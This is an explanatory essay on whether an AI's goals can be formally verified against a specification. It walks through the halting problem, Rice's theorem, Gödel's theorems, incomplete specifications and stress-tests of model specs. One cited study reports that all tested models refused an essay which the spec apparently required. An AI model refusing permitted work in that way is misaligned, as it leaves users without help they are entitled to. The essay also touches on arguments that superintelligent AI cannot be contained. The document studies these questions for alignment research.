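# Can it be proved that a self-modifying AI's goals match its developers' specification?

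## Background: programs, specifications and questions no program can answer

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. An AI system is a program, so one could conceivably prove that it has the goals its developers specified and no others. Such a proof is hard to get because developers seldom have a specification precise enough to prove anything about, and because a system that rewrites itself can make a proof about one version invalid for the next. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also proved theorems about questions that no program can answer and statements that no fixed set of axioms can settle. People cite these theorems to argue that trying to verify an AI's goals is hopeless. The theorems are correct, but whether they apply to a given AI system depends on details that are easy to leave out.

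### Three questions in one

The question "Are the system's goals fully specified by its developers?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Some notation helps to separate them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system as a program M that takes an input i and returns an output M(i). It models what the developers want as another program, a judge function J, which takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input and 0 if it is not. A judge function is about the simplest kind of formal specification. Real specifications are often written in ordinary language, or concern aims rather than single outputs, but the same three questions apply to them.

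Conformity means that the system as it stands does what the specification requires:

for every input i: J(i, M(i)) = 1

Completeness of the specification means that the specification settles what is wanted in every case that can arise. Let W(i, o) be 1 if the developers would in fact accept output o for input i, and 0 if they would not. Then completeness is:

for every input i that can arise and every output o: J(i, o) = W(i, o)

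The system M does not appear in this formula. The difficulty is that W stands for a fact about the developers, not for anything they have written down.

Persistence means that conformity still holds after every change the system makes to itself. Call the system at launch M₀, and let U be its update rule, the procedure that turns one version into the next. An update usually depends on data the system has taken in, so Mₙ₊₁ = U(Mₙ, dₙ), where dₙ is the data available at the n-th update. Persistence is then:

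for every n, every sequence of data d₀, d₁, d₂, … and every input i: J(i, Mₙ(i)) = 1

When n = 0, persistence is just conformity, so persistence is the stronger claim. Neither implies completeness, because a system can conform forever to a specification that omits what its developers cared about most. Melo and colleagues use the field's usual names for part of this, with "outer alignment" meaning getting the judge function right and "inner alignment" referring to whether the system implements it.

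A simple controller for a pump that fills a tank illustrates all three questions. The controller reads the tank's level, a whole number from 0 to 255, and uses a table to look up one of four pump settings, from 0 (off) to 3 (full speed). The specification requires a setting of 0 or 1 when the level is above 200. The corresponding judge function J(i, o) is 0 when the level i is above 200 and the setting o is 2 or 3, and 1 otherwise. The controller may also rewrite its own table, for example because the tank has been refilling too slowly.

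Conformity is easy to check here, because only the 55 entries for levels 201 to 255 matter and anyone can read them. Of the 4²⁵⁶ possible tables, only one in 2⁵⁵ (about one in 36 quadrillion) conforms, but checking any given table still takes just 55 lookups. Completeness fails, because a table with 0 in every entry passes the judge function but lets the tank run dry, which nobody wanted. Persistence depends on the update rule. The 55 lookups can't establish it, because they show what entry 230 contains today, not what the controller will write there next week.

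### Programs as inputs to other programs

A program is a finite text, and one program can take the text of another as its input, as compilers and virus scanners do. A verifier would take a system's text and a specification, and return yes if the system meets the specification and no if it doesn't.

The theory of what such programs can do deals with infinite families of yes/no questions, one for each possible input. "Is this number prime?" is such a family. It is decidable, which means that some program halts with the right answer for every number. A family is semi-decidable if some program confirms every "yes" but may run for ever when the answer is "no".

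The question "Does program p halt on input x?" is semi-decidable, because if p halts, running it on x will eventually show this. If p is still running after a year, that doesn't show it will never halt. The same is true of whether a program ever violates its specification when there are infinitely many possible inputs. A tester can keep adding inputs and run each for a few steps at a time, so that one endless computation does not block the rest. This search will eventually find an unacceptable output if there is one, but it can't establish at any stage that there is none.

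If a family of questions is semi-decidable but not decidable, no program can confirm every "no" answer. If one could, we could run it alongside the program that confirms every "yes" and wait for whichever finished first, which would make the family decidable.

### The halting problem

The family of questions just mentioned, whether a given program halts on a given input, is called the halting problem, and it is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual modern proof, which runs as follows.

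1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always halts, and returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not.
2. Use H as a part of a new program q. Given the text of a program p, q runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
3. If H returns "yes", q enters an endless loop. If H returns "no", q halts at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. Inside q, H has to return a verdict on whether q halts on q.
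5. If the verdict is "yes", q loops, and the verdict was wrong. If the verdict is "no", q halts, and the verdict was wrong. H had to return one or the other, so H is not always right, which contradicts step 1.

Once H is given, q is easy to understand. Take the simplest H, a program that returns "no" to everything. The corresponding q halts at once on every input, so H is wrong about it. A better H would get that q right but fail on a different q, built from the better H. The theorem therefore gives a counterexample for each candidate H, not a single program that every candidate gets wrong.

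The proof also depends on the word "always" in step 1. Suppose instead that H may run forever on some inputs but is right whenever it returns a verdict. Such an H can run forever on q, in which case q never finishes either and H has given no wrong verdict. The proof therefore doesn't rule out programs that sometimes fail to return a verdict but never return a wrong one.

Questions about individual programs can be very hard. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and prints one digit for each pair it finds. The program will print digits for ever only if there are infinitely many twin primes. This is the twin prime conjecture, which has been neither proved nor disproved. A verifier for arbitrary programs would have to settle it.

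Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks credit with the theorem, proves slightly different results. Its machines compute the endless digits of real numbers and are meant never to stop, and as Hamkins and Nenu point out, the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Turing proved that no program decides whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, and from this that no program decides whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The argument in the steps above is in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" first appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. In the letter *An impossible program*, Strachey (1965) still called the result folklore among programmers and wrote that he had never seen a proof in print, though Turing had once given him one in a railway carriage.

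The question Turing treated, now called the printing problem, is the more useful of the two for thinking about AI systems, because asking whether a program will ever print a particular symbol is similar to asking whether a controller will ever choose a particular setting.

### Reduction

Nearly every other undecidability proof uses a reduction from a problem already known to be undecidable. To reduce problem A to problem B is to give a program that turns each question in A into a question in B with the same answer. Anyone with a program that decides B could then decide A by translating each question and running that program on the translation. So if A is undecidable, B must be too.

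No program can decide the printing problem, which is whether a given program ever prints a given symbol. For any program p and input x, we can choose a symbol that p never uses, say #, and write a new program that runs p on x and prints # if p halts. The new program prints # exactly when p halts on x, so a program that decided the printing problem would also decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

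Reducing the halting problem to the printing problem shows that printing is at least as hard as halting. The reverse reduction alone would show only that printing is no harder than halting, which could be true even if printing were trivial. In *The origins of the halting problem*, Lucas (2021) constructs this reverse reduction by altering the machine's instructions so that any instruction that prints a 0 leads straight to a halt, and any instruction from which no 0 can follow leads into an endless loop. The altered machine halts exactly when the original prints a 0. Together, the two reductions show that the problems are equally hard.

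Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute, also comes from a reduction of the halting problem.

All such arguments require the translated questions to belong to B. The reduction above produces a program that contains an arbitrary p. This works if B is about all programs, but not if B is about pump controllers that consist of a 256-entry table, because such a table cannot contain an arbitrary p.

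### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

Unlike the limits described so far, which apply to programs, Gödel's limits apply to proofs in formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference in which a machine can check every step. A program called a proof checker, which can be quite small, can therefore decide whether a given text is a valid proof. Whether a statement has a proof at all is only semi-decidable in general. A program can check all texts in order of length, and the search will end if a proof exists.

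A formal system is consistent if no statement has both a proof and a disproof (a proof of its negation) in it. An inconsistent system is useless because every statement is provable in it. A system is sound if everything provable in it is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, calls soundness honesty and compares a consistent but unsound system to a government that denies a reactor fire with a false story that stays free of contradiction until somebody confesses.

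Whether consistency is enough to guarantee that a proved claim is true depends on the claim. If a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves that a controller never picks a forbidden setting, the claim must be true, because a violation at some step would be a finite computation, and writing it out would give a disproof. A proof that the controller eventually shuts down requires the system to be sound, not just consistent, because if the controller never shuts down, no single step shows that the claim is false.

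Logicians also call a formal system complete if every statement in its language has either a proof or a disproof. This has nothing to do with completeness of a specification. Gödel's theorems are about the logicians' kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives them in roughly this form:

- First incompleteness theorem: in any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, some statement has neither a proof nor a disproof.
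- Second incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent and can carry out a little more arithmetic, F contains no proof that F is consistent.

Oberhoff derives both theorems from one short program, P, which lists all texts and halts if it finds a proof in F that P never halts. The first theorem holds because such a proof would make P halt, and F could then confirm this step by step and so contradict itself. A proof in F that P does halt would have a false conclusion, which is impossible if F is sound. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified statement for which consistency is enough. The second theorem holds because F can prove that if F is consistent, P never halts. A proof in F that F is consistent would therefore yield the proof that makes P halt.

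Löb's theorem, a closely related result, limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. These results do not apply to every formal system. For example, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and so is the arithmetic of the real numbers.

### Undecidable is not the same as unprovable

The word "undecidable" has two meanings in this literature, and the encyclopedia entry warns against confusing them. An infinite family of questions is undecidable if no program answers all of them correctly. A single statement is also called undecidable if it can be neither proved nor disproved in a chosen formal system F. Here, "undecidable" always refers to a family of questions, and "unprovable in F" to a single statement.

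Whether one particular AI system conforms to one precise specification can't be an undecidable question. The answer is either yes or no, so it is given correctly either by a program that prints "yes" and stops or by one that prints "no" and stops. To know which program is correct, however, we need a proof.

A statement about a single program can be unprovable, though always relative to a formal system. A variation on Oberhoff's program turns the pump controller into an example. The controller has a table that conforms to the specification and that it never rewrites, a step counter that can grow without limit, and a proof checker for the formal system F. At step n, it checks whether the n-th text in a list of all texts is a proof in F that this very controller never picks setting 2 or 3 above level 200. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own text.) If the text is such a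 proof, the controller picks setting 3 at that step, whatever the level. Otherwise, it uses the table as usual.

Suppose the n-th text were such a proof. Then at step n, with the level at 201, the controller would pick setting 3. Tracing the computation would give a disproof in F of the same statement, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, the search never finds a proof, and the controller always conforms to its specification, although this cannot be proved in F.

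Yet we have just proved that the controller conforms. The proof assumes that F is consistent, which F itself cannot prove, but it works in a formal system that adds this assumption as an axiom. The encyclopedia notes that incompleteness never concerns provability in an absolute sense, since any statement unprovable in one system is provable in another, if only by making it an axiom. The question is then whether the added axiom deserves belief. An engineer can avoid this question more simply by deleting the search. The controller will behave exactly as before, and 55 lookups will be enough to prove that it conforms.

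If a family of questions is undecidable, every sound formal system leaves some of those questions open. Otherwise, a program could decide any question in the family by listing the system's proofs until it found one that settled the question. If a family is decidable, even a very weak system of arithmetic can prove each correct answer. Undecidability does not show which questions a given formal system leaves open, or whether they include the one about the AI system that someone wants to verify.

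The undecidability of alignment therefore does not imply that nobody can prove a particular system aligned. Melo and colleagues, who argue that alignment is undecidable, reject that inference themselves. Their result is about an arbitrary AI system, with "arbitrary" being what they call the keyword, and they recommend building systems from parts that already come with proofs. Their closing remarks are slightly less precise, because they write that there are many AIs that "can not be proven to be aligned or not" without naming a formal system for the proof. The claim is right for each sound formal system taken separately, but their reduction to the halting problem does not exhibit any AI system whose alignment no sound formal system can prove or disprove.

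## Checking whether the specification settles every case

A proof of conformity is only as useful as the specification. No calculation can compare the judge function J with W, the developers' actual wishes, but examining J alone can reveal some faults, and two properties help to find them.

J is satisfiable if every input has at least one acceptable output:

for every input i there is an output o with J(i, o) = 1

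J is determinate if every input has exactly one acceptable output.

If J is not satisfiable, no system can conform to it, because for some input every possible output is wrong. If J is satisfiable but not determinate, systems that behave differently can all conform to it. Neither property makes a specification complete. For example, a judge function that demands full speed from the pump at every level is determinate, but a system that conformed to it would flood the building.

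### Which judge functions a program can check

No program can decide either property for every computable J. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Take any program p and input x, let the outputs be whole numbers, and define J(i, o) as 1 if p halts on x at exactly step o, and 0 otherwise. This J is easy to compute by running p on x for o steps and checking whether it halts at the last one. If p halts on x, it does so at exactly one step, so every input i has exactly one acceptable output, and J is both satisfiable and determinate. If p never halts on x, no input i has an acceptable output, so J is neither satisfiable nor determinate.

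That construction needs infinitely many possible outputs, but limiting them to a finite number does not help if there are still infinitely many inputs. For each input i, let J accept only output 0 if p is still running after i steps, and no output if p has halted by then. J then has both properties exactly when p never halts.

When there are finitely many inputs and outputs, a program can try every pair. The pump controller has 256 × 4 = 1,024 pairs. Running J on all of them shows that two settings are acceptable at each level above 200 and four at every other level. J is therefore satisfiable, but it never narrows the choice to one setting at any level, and 4²⁰¹ × 2⁵⁵ = 2⁴⁵⁷ different tables conform to it.

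The list of pairs also shows that the table of all zeros conforms because the rule requires nothing at level 200 or below. If the rule also required a setting of at least 1 below level 50, that table would no longer conform. The rule would still allow any setting from level 50 to level 200, which the developers may have intended.

The 1,024 evaluations cannot reveal the gap left by sensor failure, because J evaluates settings against the sensor's reading, not the water in the tank. If the cable breaks and no number arrives, J has no input. The engineer can fix this by adding a 257th input, "no reading", for which only setting 0 is acceptable. A sensor stuck at 0 is harder to deal with, because 0 is also the correct reading for an empty tank. To tell the two apart, J would need a history of readings as input, and ten readings in a row already give 256¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10²⁴. Enumeration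 finds every gap, but only within the chosen set of inputs, so anyone who claims the specification is complete also has to defend that choice.

### Sufficient completeness

Computer scientists faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they were looking for ways to specify data types. A data type is a kind of stored object, such as a list, together with the operations that build, change and read it. Guttag (1976) explored specifying a data type with algebraic axioms, which are equations between combinations of operations, without saying how a program will implement the type. A specification has enough axioms, a property called sufficient completeness, if they fix the result of every expression that reads a value out of the data type. The classic reference on this property is Guttag and Horning, *The algebraic specification of abstract data types* (1978).

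Suppose the pump controller keeps a log of its readings. The operation "empty" gives a log with nothing in it, add(g, n) puts reading n at the end of log g, drop(g) removes the latest reading, and last(g) returns the latest reading. Two axioms look like enough:

last(add(g, n)) = n

drop(add(g, n)) = g

These two axioms settle most expressions. If the controller adds 40 and then 90 to an empty log and drops one reading, the axioms imply that the latest reading is 40. But they don't settle last(empty), the value the controller uses before any reading has arrived. One program might return 0, which permits full speed, and another might return 255, which doesn't, yet both would satisfy the axioms. Adding two more axioms, last(empty) = 255 and drop(empty) = empty, makes the specification sufficiently complete.

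Sufficient completeness and consistency of the axioms correspond to the two properties of a judge function. Sufficiently complete axioms allow at most one result for each expression that reads a value. If they are also consistent, meaning they never imply two different results for the same expression, they allow exactly one.

Sufficient completeness is undecidable in general, but Nipkow and Weikum, in *A Decidability Result about Sufficient-Completeness of Axiomatically Specified Abstract Data Types*, identify a class of specifications for which a program can decide it. They treat each axiom as a rule for replacing its left side with its right side. Three conditions have to hold:

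- No variable occurs twice on the left side of any axiom.
- Every expression can be rewritten until no rule applies to it any more.
- The order in which the rules are applied makes no difference to the final result.

The four log axioms meet all three conditions. An engineer who writes specifications in this style can therefore have a machine check for missing cases. However, the machine can confirm only that the axioms give an answer, not that the answer is right. It would also have accepted last(empty) = 0, which lets the pump run at full speed before anyone knows how full the tank is.

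### Training as an incomplete specification

Developers of machine-learning systems rarely write axioms. They adjust a model until it does well on a set of examples, then test it on held-back examples from the same source. This procedure, treated as a specification, accepts any model whose average score on the held-back examples is high enough. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on this test. Such models can behave very differently on other inputs.

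D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference, however carefully the model is fitted. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. Solving the model's equations gives a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and under 5% for the second. They show two fits to the same data whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

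They then looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the usual test images, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual images was a weak predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

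Language models showed the effect too. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch and adapted each of them 20 times to the task of rating how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and those of people. The team also measured how closely each model's associations between professions and gender matched the actual share of women in those professions. This correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The training task did not determine how much a model should rely on gender, so that varied by chance from model to model.

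These experiments are from 2020, and the models were tiny by current standards. The larger of the two image classifiers varied less than ResNet-50 on some of the harder tests and more on others, so the results don't show that scale removes the problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can never cover every possible behaviour, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It doesn't measure how much two training runs of a current model would differ.

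D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating required behaviours explicitly and testing for each one. Each test in effect adds a clause to the specification. The training procedure still leaves open whatever nobody thought to test, including which goals a model acquires when several would have earned the same reward.

### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers of large language models also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Users and the companies that build on the model cannot override the hard rules at the top. Most other rules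 are defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything else.

The ranking settles conflicts between levels but not within one. For these and other unclear cases, OpenAI provides considerations to weigh, worked examples, and a preamble about the company's aims. OpenAI doesn't claim that these cover every case. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described its overarching goals as "too broad to dictate specific actions" in complex cases where they might conflict. In 2026 it compared the document to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance and needs something like case law to supplement it.

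The text of the Model Spec also keeps changing. OpenAI's release notes list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The latest, on 18 August, clarified how a model should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Anyone who claims a model conforms to the Model Spec therefore has to say which version they mean.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for the gaps. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The team then added versions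 that lean towards one value or the other and removed failed attempts, which left more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

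Models from different companies could disagree simply because the companies have different intentions, so the part of the study that tests five OpenAI models against the Model Spec is more informative. Zhang and colleagues describe the Model Spec as the only detailed document of its kind that was public at the time. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. The table shows how often they flagged answers as non-compliant or ambiguous in samples of 1,000 scenarios each.

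| Scenarios | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault, because if the Model Spec allowed some answer, one of the five would probably comply. Such a scenario may be an input with no acceptable output, as described above. They found examples that seem to fit, such as requests for information that could serve legitimate research or do harm. Refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, and answering breaks the safety rules.

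I don't think the numbers establish that much, because five failures don't prove that every possible answer would fail. The requests with high disagreement may also be harder, which would explain why flags of every kind became more common. In one of the paper's examples, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges flagged all five refusals. Zhang and colleagues read the Model Spec as calling for the essay, so on their reading an acceptable answer existed and the models failed to give it.

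The study also found the opposite kind of gap, where very different answers all pass. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing. The judges accepted all these answers, so the Model Spec as they read it does not settle whether a refusal alone is good enough.

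A more basic problem is that the judges often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 found the resulting curriculum compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because it left out well-established science. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most to different readings of the text rather than to mistakes.

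This could not happen with a formal judge function, because everyone who runs J on the same input and output gets the same result. When the specification is a document in ordinary language, each reader applies a somewhat different J, and the result can depend heavily on who reads it. Among the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, the judges flagged all five answers in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough.

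*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite, which reduces this problem by adding to the text. The suite has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short note on what compliance means in that case. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be sufficient without the notes, but that the notes make grading more accurate. The models they tested complied on 72% to 89% of the prompts. These scores measure conformity but are little evidence of completeness, because a suite built clause by clause contains no prompts for situations that no clause covers.

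### Are the gaps unavoidable?

Lawyers and economists have long studied the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, though it looks complete.

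Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers leave gaps for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts. Neither group can think of every circumstance, and working out and writing down the ones they can think of takes time and money. Some of what they care about also cannot be put in a form that a court could verify or an AI system could learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to assign the right reward to every input-output pair, and there are far too many possible outputs to go through.

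This argument rests on experience and the effort involved, not on a theorem, and it is stronger for some systems than others. For the pump, someone could write down the right verdict for all 1,024 pairs of level and setting in an afternoon. The argument is strongest for systems that act in the open world, where nobody can list the inputs in advance. The stuck sensor shows how easily even a pump can become such a system.

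One reply is that a specification doesn't need to settle everything, and often shouldn't. A determinate judge function for the pump is the finished table in another form, because it names the one permitted setting at every level. Writing it takes as much work as building the controller and is just as prone to mistakes. A short rule about high levels is useful because it leaves the rest to whoever fills in the table. OpenAI's defaults intentionally leave tone and format to the user. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves describe contracts that are deliberately incomplete, because the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more or to have a third party, such as a court, fill the gap.

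I find this reply convincing, but J alone cannot show which gaps are deliberate. It returns 1 for setting 3 at level 150, where the developers may not mind, and also for setting 0 at level 5, where they certainly do. The developers can state in writing where they mean to allow a choice, for example "any setting is acceptable between levels 50 and 200". A reviewer can then treat any other place where J allows several outputs as a possible mistake.

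That still leaves the cases nobody foresaw. Developers can revise the specification once such a case turns up, but by then the system may already have acted. They can also require the system to stop and ask, but this works only if it recognises that the specification doesn't settle the case. More ambitiously, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that fill gaps as people do with contracts, by drawing on the surrounding laws and customs. But if a system fills the gaps itself, a proof that it conforms to the written text doesn't show that it fills them well.

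## Testing whether Rice's theorem rules out a verifier

Suppose developers are happy with their specification and want a verifier that works for every AI system. People who think such a verifier is impossible usually cite a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem does rule out one kind of verifier, but some writers have drawn much stronger conclusions from it and the halting problem, including that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI and that misalignment is inevitable.

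### The theorem and its conditions

A program returns outputs for some inputs and may run for ever on others. Two programs behave alike if they return the same outputs for the same inputs and run for ever on the same inputs. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether a given program has a property P if three conditions hold:

- The question covers all programs in some general-purpose programming language.
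- P is a behavioural property, which means that if two programs behave alike, either both have P or neither does.
- P is non-trivial, which means that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

The property can be very simple. "Returns 0 for input 0" meets all three conditions, so no program can decide it for every program.

The theorem needs all of these conditions. A verifier can decide whether a program halts within five steps on input 0 by running it for five steps. That property isn't behavioural, because a fast program and a slow one can return the same outputs. Every program returns at most one output for each input, so that property is trivial, and a verifier that always returns "yes" decides it correctly. If the question covers only pump controllers that consist of a 256-entry table, a verifier can use 55 lookups to decide whether a given controller conforms.

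Writers on AI often misstate the conditions of Rice's theorem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer). Having more than 100 internal states is a non-trivial property, but anyone can check it by counting. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) refers to "any sufficiently complex property", but complexity is not one of the theorem's conditions. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) defines the theorem correctly but gives as an example whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state. Two networks can return the same outputs through different internal states, so showing that this question is undecidable requires a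 separate proof.

### Proof from the halting problem

The usual proof reduces the halting problem to the question about P. Let S be a program that runs for ever on every input, and suppose that S lacks P. Because P is non-trivial, some program G has it. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program N that works as follows:

1. Given an input i, N puts i aside and runs p on x.
2. If p halts, N runs G on i and returns whatever G returns.

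If p halts on x, N behaves exactly like G, so N has P. If p never halts on x, N never gets past step 1 and behaves exactly like S, so N lacks P. So N has P exactly when p halts on x, and a program that decided P would also decide the halting problem.

If S has P, the same construction works with a program G that lacks P. N then lacks P exactly when p halts on x.

### A program that runs its own verifier

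A more direct proof turns a supposed verifier against itself. Melo and colleagues describe it for AI systems in general, and the pump controller makes it concrete. Suppose a verifier V always halts and is always right about whether a pump controller conforms to the specification, which forbids settings 2 and 3 above level 200. An engineer can then write a controller that has access to its own text and does the following whenever a level arrives:

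1. It runs V on its own text and the specification.
2. If V returns "yes", it picks setting 3, whatever the level.
3. If V returns "no", it picks setting 0, whatever the level.

If V returns "yes", the controller runs the pump at full speed at level 230, which violates the specification. If V returns "no", the controller always picks 0, which the specification allows at every level. V is wrong in both cases, so no such V exists.

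The same trick proves Rice's theorem for any P that meets the conditions. The new program behaves like a program that lacks P if V returns "yes", and like one that has P if V returns "no".

Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function J is satisfiable, since otherwise the program might have no way to prove a "no" wrong.

The proof also requires the controller to contain V, so the engineer can't build this counterexample if V is too large for the controller's memory. Melo and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. They conclude that in practice, checking one computer takes a much larger one, which then needs a still larger one to check it.

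V can also avoid a wrong verdict by returning "don't know", just as a program that tests for halting can avoid one by never returning a verdict.

### Programs that never answer

Conformity to a judge function J is a behavioural property, and it is non-trivial if J is satisfiable and rejects at least one output. Melo and colleagues correctly conclude that no program can decide, for every AI system M, whether M conforms to J.

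Melo and colleagues also give a reduction from the halting problem, in which a new program first simulates M. If M halts, the new program goes on to compute something that has the property. If M doesn't halt, the new program never returns anything, and the proof works only if such a program fails to conform. They don't state this assumption, and their formula for conformity, J(i, M(i)) = 1, doesn't settle whether it holds, because there is no M(i) to judge.

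The result holds whether S has the property or lacks it, because the proof of Rice's theorem covers both cases. But the ruling matters in practice. If the pump controller hangs while the motor is at full speed, the tank may overflow, yet the controller would still satisfy a specification that counts silence as conforming.

The ruling also changes how hard the question is. If silence counts as conforming, the claim is:

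for every input i and every number of steps n: if M halts on i within n steps with output o, then J(i, o) = 1

For any given i and n, a program can check this by running M for n steps, so testing every pair in turn will eventually find a violation if there is one. Logicians call a claim of this form Π⁰₁. The Π means that the claim begins with "for every", the 1 means that it has only one layer of such phrases, and the 0 means that the variables stand for whole numbers or things that whole numbers can encode. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A single exception would refute it, but checking even numbers one by one can't prove it because there are infinitely many.

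If the specification requires an answer, the claim becomes:

for every input i there is a number of steps n such that M halts on i within n steps with an output o for which J(i, o) = 1

This form is called Π⁰₂ because it has two layers, "for every" followed by "there is". The twin prime conjecture, that for every number m there is a pair of twin primes above m, has the same form. A system's failure to answer so far never refutes such a claim, because the system may still answer.

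In general, no search can confirm every "yes" answer to a Π⁰₂ question, or every "no" answer either. Two programs show this for conformity. Take any program p, any input x and a satisfiable J.

- Program A runs p on x and returns an acceptable output if p halts. A conforms exactly when p halts on x. A search that could confirm every failure to conform would therefore confirm every case in which p never halts.
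- Program B takes a whole number i as its input and runs p on x for i steps. If p is still running, B returns an acceptable output, and if p has halted, B enters an endless loop. B conforms exactly when p never halts on x. A search that could confirm every case of conformity would therefore also confirm every case in which p never halts.

No program can confirm every case in which a system never answers, because the halting problem is only semi-decidable. So if the specification requires answers, even unlimited testing may fail to expose a violation. Trusting a proof of conformity also requires assuming more than the consistency of the formal system, which is enough for a Π⁰₁ claim but not for a Π⁰₂ claim such as "the system answers every input."

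The simplest way to avoid this extra difficulty is to set a deadline. If the specification requires an acceptable output within a million steps, a missed deadline is a violation that a tester can observe, so the claim is Π⁰₁ again. For the pump's 256 levels, the claim is also decidable, because a program can run the controller at each level until the deadline. For infinitely many inputs, the claim may be undecidable even with a deadline.

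### Suspicious software and harmful programs

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents four variations on the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley. In the last one, an engineer with a bad reputation delivers software to control a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot has to release her if the software is harmless and keep her in custody if it would ever send a train onto a track where people are working. The engineer promises that the software always halts within a time proportional to the length of its input. There is a right answer, and the robot has all the information and as much time as it needs.

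Englert and colleagues prove that no robot can always tell whether switch software is harmless. For any program b and input y, one can write switch software that, given an input of length n, simulates the first n steps of b on y. The software runs the dangerous instruction if b halts within those steps, and otherwise stops without running it. The software always halts on time, but some input triggers the dangerous instruction if and only if b halts on y. A robot that could always tell whether such software is harmless could therefore solve the halting problem.

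This argument doesn't use Rice's theorem. The theorem wouldn't apply, because a promise about running time restricts the class of programs, and because whether a particular instruction ever runs is an internal property of a program. So a question can be undecidable even when Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

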